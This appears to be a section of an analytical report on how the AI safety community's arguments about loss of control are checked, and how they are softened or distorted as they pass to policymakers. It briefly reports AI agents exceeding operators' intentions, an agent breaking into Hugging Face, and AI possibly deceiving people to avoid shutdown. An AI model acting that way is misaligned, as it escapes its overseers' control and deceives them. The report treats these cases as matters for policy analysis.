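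*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with experts in the field, held between March 2023 and February 2024, which included a question about the community's big mistakes. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, the 17 experts mainly complained that the community relied too much on theoretical arguments and was too insular. Daniel Filan, a researcher at METR, remarked that if people who were very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, we might suspect that something had gone wrong. Seventeen people are too few to represent the field, but insiders have less reason than rivals to exaggerate their community's faults.

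Part of the insularity was deliberate. Transformer explains that many people feared that talking loudly about superintelligence would encourage others to race to build it. What happened after Sam Altman read Bostrom's book suggests they were right to worry. But staying quiet meant that fewer people outside the field examined the arguments.

Defenders can reply that the two most influential messengers, Hinton and Bengio, came from outside the community. Both were well known long before they campaigned about AI risk, and neither needed the community's grants or forums. This is a strong reply, because a few independent people can provide as much evidence as a large group. Suppose a hundred insiders with a correlation of 0.5 provide as much evidence as two independent people. Two equally reliable and entirely independent outsiders would double the total.

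How independent the two men are depends on the claim. They can judge from their own research what neural networks might learn, but a flaw in the older argument about why a capable system would seek control could mislead them as well as the insiders. They have also been close colleagues for years, so their agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than agreement between two unconnected researchers. Severin Field's survey provides better evidence of independence. Many of the AI experts surveyed expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control, although few of them knew the safety community's term for the idea.

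A second reply is that experiments don't depend on trust. If a safety group reports that a model deceives its users, anyone who doubts the result can repeat the test. In principle this is the best answer to the charge of groupthink, since a failed replication would expose a mistake no matter how many friends shared it.

It is less clear how often anyone independently checks alignment results. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, checked whether ten alignment papers cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external team's attempt to break the result. None did. With only ten papers, the true share could be as high as 28%. Navaie coded the papers alone and was proposing rules that would require such checks. The test is also rather strict, because other researchers have rarely had time to replicate a new paper's central claim before it is published.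 A search for later attempts to repeat the experiments would have been fairer. Nine of the ten papers discussed their limitations in some detail, which suggests that the researchers were still questioning their own work.

Outsiders also can't fully examine the most capable models, because the companies keep them closed. One former OpenAI employee told Transformer that claims about how good AI will be faced a much lower bar for publication than claims about its drawbacks. If so, company review biases the published record towards optimism, while critics see a bias towards alarm in the safety community. Outside readers can't assume that these two biases cancel out.

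Outsiders can check insiders' claims against events, which no community controls. The attack on Hugging Face was good independent evidence that an AI agent can escape a test. But outsiders still depend heavily on insiders' arguments about whether a future system could become impossible to stop.

The field's defenders also say that every new field starts small. For years most academics regarded alignment as "very fringe", as Krueger put it, and people who took it seriously had hardly anyone else to talk to. The field probably looks closed partly because few people tried to join it. A few people who know each other can also work quickly, whereas publishing at even the fastest conferences takes about three months, a long time when new models appear so often.

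That excuse gets weaker as the field grows. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years. Some 2,000 to 2,500 people were due to complete research fellowships in 2026, more than the whole field employed a year earlier. But if most of them learn from the same mentors, read the same forums and apply to the same funders, the number of independent opinions will grow much less than the number of people. In the formula, n would rise while r stayed the same. A few experienced people from aviation safety or computer security, or a few well-informed sceptics, might find more of the field's mistakes than another thousand graduates of its own courses.

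## What is lost or altered when the ideas are passed on?

Most officials will hear a field's arguments from someone who has shortened and reworded them, however many independent experts the field has. Elihu Katz thought opinion leaders choose what to pass on and interpret it for their friends. People who brief officials about AI do this too. An experiment about a household chemical gives some idea of how much a warning can change as people pass it on.

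### Passing on a warning about triclosan

In *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015) studied how people pass on information about triclosan, a common antibacterial agent whose safety was in dispute. One person spent 18 minutes reading six media articles with different views of triclosan, then discussed it with a second person who had read none of them. The first person left, a third came in, and the second told the third about triclosan. The researchers ran 15 of these chains, with about ten people in each, and recorded every conversation.

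The conversations contained 61 separate items of information in all, such as a side effect in mice. In the chain described most fully, the first person mentioned 30 items, and 13 of these came up again in the next conversation. Only three reached the end of the chain, all of them distorted. Participants also introduced seven new items along the way, and two of these were among the five items that remained at the end.

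The messages in different chains also became less alike. At the start, about half the items in one chain's message were missing from another's, and by the tenth position 87% were missing. One chain ended up focusing on Greenpeace protests and another on breast-feeding.

The general impression survived better than the facts. The researchers marked each sentence as negative, positive or neutral about triclosan. According to their fitted curves, about 24% of the negative sentences remained at the tenth position but 11% of the positive ones did, so the message became shorter and more alarming.

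Speakers who thought triclosan dangerous tended to drop the reassuring sentences, while less worried speakers tended to drop the alarming ones. This tendency was weak, with a correlation of 0.25, so a speaker's opinion explained only about 6% of the variation. The researchers measured that opinion after the conversations, which may already have changed it.

Listeners, in turn, moved towards the tone of what they heard. Moussaïd and colleagues described this with a simple rule:

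new view = old view + s × (share of negative statements − old view)

Views run from 0 (not dangerous at all) to 1 (extremely dangerous). A listener's view moves toward the share of negative statements in the message, counting only positive and negative statements. The researchers estimated s, the fraction of that gap the listener closes, at 0.45. Someone at 0.4 who hears a message that is 80% negative therefore moves to 0.58. That person then passes on a slightly more worried version, which affects the next listener.

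Warnings don't always grow stronger as they are passed on. The participants were already fairly worried about chemicals in food and cosmetics, at 0.65 on average. In simulations of longer chains, the message usually drifted towards what the group already believed, so a balanced message became alarming among worried people and reassuring among relaxed ones. If AI is similar, a warning about extinction should become stronger as it passes between people who already fear AI, and milder as it passes between officials who don't.

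The participants had no notes and no reason to care about accuracy, whereas people who brief officials usually bring documents. The scientists' 2023 statement about extinction reached politicians intact, but it contained no argument to lose. The longer case for why an AI system might escape control is more like the six articles, because parts of its argument could be lost in retelling.

### Leaving out the most alarming claim

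Some of the omissions are deliberate. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie heads CeSIA, a French AI safety think tank. Segerie (2026), in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, describes a joint submission by around ten civil society organisations to an international consultation. Most had signed a public call for "red lines", limits that AI developers and users must never cross. Their submission referred repeatedly to "shared understanding of unacceptable risks" but did not name a single risk, not even cyberattacks.

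The organisations meant the document to gain them access to officials. They feared that naming a risk senior officials doubted would lead them to dismiss the whole submission before reading the rest. CeSIA hesitated for two weeks and asked the others to name the risks, but eventually declined to sign and sent its own submission.

This is good evidence of omission because, by Segerie's account, the organisations took catastrophic risk seriously in private. But he does not name them, and he acknowledges that he runs a group, CeSIA, that would benefit if donors paid for more outspoken advocacy. He also admits that CeSIA once removed the page about risks from its website to look more institutional, which he now considers a mistake. He says that almost all the think tanks whose staff talk to him freely about extinction obscure the subject in public.

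Another of his examples is Connor Leahy's complaint that Yoshua Bengio's October 2025 update omitted, or even downplayed, the gravest dangers. Calling this self-censorship seems less fair, because Bengio warns about extinction under his own name, but in these reports he has to summarise other people's research. The next full report, four months later, covered loss of control, but an official who read only the update would have missed the danger that worries Bengio most.

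Segerie's best-known statistic comes from the 1,534 written submissions to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI governance. His team searched them for particular words and found "takeover" in only one. A reader then had a language model check every submission for concern about loss of control, however it was worded, and it found that concern in far more of them.

| What the count looked for | Submissions | Share |
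|---|---|---|
| The word "cyber" | 518 | 34% |
| Biological risks | 32 | 2% |
| The word "superintelligence" | 15 | 1% |
| The word "takeover" | 1 | 0.1% |
| Concern about loss of control, in any words | 108 | 7% |
| Extinction, human disempowerment or uncontrollable superintelligence | about 9 | 0.6% |

The African Union, for example, warned that AI might itself be the "bad actor" and deceive people to avoid being shut down. A search for "takeover" would miss this warning. Segerie accepted that his search had been too narrow, but replied that losing control of an AI system is not the same as human extinction. He read 64 submissions that his team's software had tagged as about AI with its own goals, and found about nine that described the danger in such terms.

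More importantly, none of these counts measures self-censorship. An organisation that works on children's privacy may leave out extinction because it doesn't believe in the danger or has never considered it. To show that people were holding back, someone would have to compare what they wrote with what they say in private, as Segerie could with the joint submission. The counts are more useful as a description of the material UN officials received, which contained a great deal about cyberattacks and very little about extinction.

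The case for holding back is reasonable, and Segerie makes part of it himself. He thinks an adviser can sometimes leave the worst risks out of a first meeting, especially when a useful proposal does not depend on them. For instance, an official can support AI incident reporting without having a view on superintelligence. Advocates also have reason to fear losing access to policymakers. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, observed after the Delhi summit that people in global policy circles consider talk of powerful AI impolite and associate "AGI" with American ambitions. The senior House Democrat who said that extreme predictions damage a speaker's credibility would probably have agreed with the ten organisations.

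This works best if there is a second meeting. Segerie estimates that most of the world's most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk, so for many of them the first meeting may also be the last. He also argues that a policy adopted without its rationale is easy to abandon, because the people who inherit it can't explain why it should be kept once it becomes inconvenient. ControlAI's experience suggests that advocates can also be too cautious, since many British lawmakers signed a statement that early readers had thought too alarming for anyone to sign.

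An organisation can get round the dilemma by letting someone else deliver the alarming part. AI Safety Connect, which holds large events alongside the international AI summits, has invited Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the chance of doom at 99.999%. According to an account that Segerie quotes, some policymakers left shaken. The organisers keep their reputation for moderation, but officials may remember the number and forget the reasoning, as the people in the triclosan chains did.

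### Hearing a different warning

An official can also understand a warning about losing control of AI as a warning about a more familiar danger. The renaming of Britain's AI Safety Institute looks like an example. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced in Munich on 14 February 2025 that it would become the AI Security Institute. The examples in the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* were weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, which all involve people misusing AI rather than AI acting against people's wishes. In its *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, the AI Now Institute interpreted the change as a turn towards defence and national security.

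Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change", and some evidence suggests he meant it. Ten days later, in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) cited Bengio's report for the warning that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users, and said the country must not ignore them. He repeated this to Parliament the same day in a written statement, *AI Security Institute*.

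The idea passed from researchers to Bengio's report, then to Kyle, the minister, who took it to Parliament. He repeated the conclusion and named Bengio, but left out the explanation of how a model could become dangerous without anyone misusing it. He also put the warning near the end, after mentioning weapons and fraud.

Loss of control had become more prominent by September 2026. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) told Parliament as minister for AI that AI agents had taken "consequential actions beyond what their operators intended". He said that the AI Security Institute had reported some of these incidents, and that people's ability to control AI systems must advance along with the systems' abilities. In December, Krasodomski (2026) urged Britain to use its G20 presidency to seek global guardrails against loss of control. His article, *How the UK should push for safer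 AI*, was written for Chatham House, a long-established foreign affairs institute, not a campaign group.

The new name seems to have changed what ministers emphasised in early 2025 more than what the institute studied. It also may not reflect a misunderstanding. The government could have fully understood the argument about control and still chosen "security" to sound practical and to separate the institute from arguments about bias and free speech.

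Segerie's own meetings are closer to a case of one idea replacing another. He found that Anthropic's Mythos model helped him interest ministers' advisers in cyberattacks, but their interest went no further, and some asked whether it was just hype. He also notes that a recent G7 ministerial declaration covered cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons but not loss of control. But he also points to a call to keep AI "under human control", which Finland helped initiate and 22 countries signed.

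In Congress, the familiar danger is often China. Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican whom the January 2026 survey listed as taking AGI seriously, said that if America fell behind China, "all other risks will seem tame by comparison". She had evidently heard of other risks and ranked them lower. We can't tell from this whether someone warned her about loss of control and she took it as a warning about China, or whether a different adviser had warned her about China.

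Wei Dai, a computer engineer whose argument appears in a collection called *Quotes*, thinks it could do harm if officials worry about cyberattacks instead of loss of control. Dai divides safety problems into those that leaders can understand and those that they can't. Leaders are unlikely to allow the release of a system with an unsolved problem they understand, so such a problem delays release. Once researchers solve it, leaders may approve the system even though the problems they don't understand remain. On this view, fixing AI's cybersecurity problems could bring forward a disaster caused by problems that officials never understood.

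The two sorts of problem often share solutions, though the argument assumes they don't. After one of its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI required more monitoring of its most capable models. That should help to catch an agent that breaks into computers, whether a criminal directed it or it acted on its own. An official who funds such monitoring for fear of hackers is therefore also helping with loss of control. But an official who thinks only of hackers would have no reason to object if a company trained a far more capable system under strong security.

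### Believing the warning and building AI anyway

The most damaging change occurs when someone hears that AI could be enormously powerful and decides to build it first. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, calls this an example of pessimization, in which people bring about the opposite of their goal. Anyone campaigning against something has to describe it and explain why it matters, and listeners can then consider whether they want it. Ngo gives the example of mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's usual molecules, where a campaign to stop anyone from making them could give someone the idea.

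Ngo thinks this happens most easily when campaigners have no good proposals. He expects people who learn that a technology is important, but not what to do about it, to act in their own ways, most of which will not help. He believes early AI safety advocates raised awareness but suggested few actions, and that much of the resulting interest went into founding the companies now racing to build AGI. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus similarly argues in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that people who warned of imminent AGI sped up the development they wanted to slow.

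A reply to Ngo, *Pessimization is just ordinary failure*, attributes the same history to ordinary mistakes and opponents. According to the reply, advocates underestimated how many people would hear that AI was huge and miss that it was a huge threat, and opportunists used the language of safety to raise money. The companies might have appeared without any warnings, and without safety advocates there might have been only enthusiasts, who would hardly have noticed the danger.

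In the clearest case, Sam Altman received the full warning before he helped found OpenAI, but he disagreed with the people who gave it about what to do. His case does not fit the idea that people heard only half the message.

Segerie replies to Ngo that raising awareness backfires mainly when advocates ask for nothing in particular, and that they now have clear requests, such as enforcing the European Union's rules. This is probably right, but a clear request is not enough if the listener can satisfy it by building AI. The open letter of January 2015 asked for more safety research. Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, points out that Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed it and helped found OpenAI within months. They could have seen a new laboratory as a way of doing what the letter asked. A request for outside inspection, or for a ban on superintelligence,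 is much harder to satisfy by starting a company.

Landau-Taylor predicts that governments will repeat the companies' mistake. If advocates convince American leaders that AI will decide humanity's future, he argues, the leaders will develop it for military purposes, as they have with other powerful technologies for a century, rather than regulate it to a halt. He recalls asking two leaders of the movement in 2013 about the risk of an arms race, and says both admitted that their campaign might make things worse but did not explain why the benefits would outweigh the harm.

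Bruce Westerman, an Arkansas Republican, has reasoned roughly as Landau-Taylor expects. He said that the more he learned about AI, the more he thought humankind might have been better off without it, but that "the cat's out of the bag" and it was now a race. Other members of Congress who accepted the danger instead proposed kill switches or a ban. Advocates are also not responsible for every politician who wants to race. Donald Trump wants American AI to win, but he has called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax, so that argument isn't his reason. Whether Landau-Taylor's prediction holds depends on which officials get the message and what they wanted beforehand. Holden Karnofsky made the related point in an October 2025 interview that giving a government new powers over AI is not neutral, because nobody knows who will later hold them.

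### The missing comparison

Nobody has measured what officials would have believed if they had read the original arguments, and even a full transcript of a meeting would show only how the arguments changed. In the triclosan experiment, researchers could see what each speaker dropped because they had the six articles and a recording of every conversation. Meetings about AI rarely leave such a record, and most accounts of them come from advocates who were there.

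A faithful version of the ideas might have persuaded fewer people. The AI experts in Severin Field's survey barely changed their views after reading Stuart Russell's argument. A minister's adviser who hears only about cyberattacks might have given up on Nick Bostrom's book and done nothing about AI. But some of the officials who received the submission that named no risk might have taken a plain account of extinction risk seriously, as many British parliamentarians did.

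An experiment could help settle this. Researchers could randomly send legislative offices an original argument, a summary that mentions extinction, or a summary that leaves it out, then ask the legislators weeks later what they think the main danger is and which policies they support. The Schiffs' email experiment covered thousands of state offices, so finding enough offices should be feasible. It would be harder to get legislators, and not just their aides, to read the material and answer the questions.
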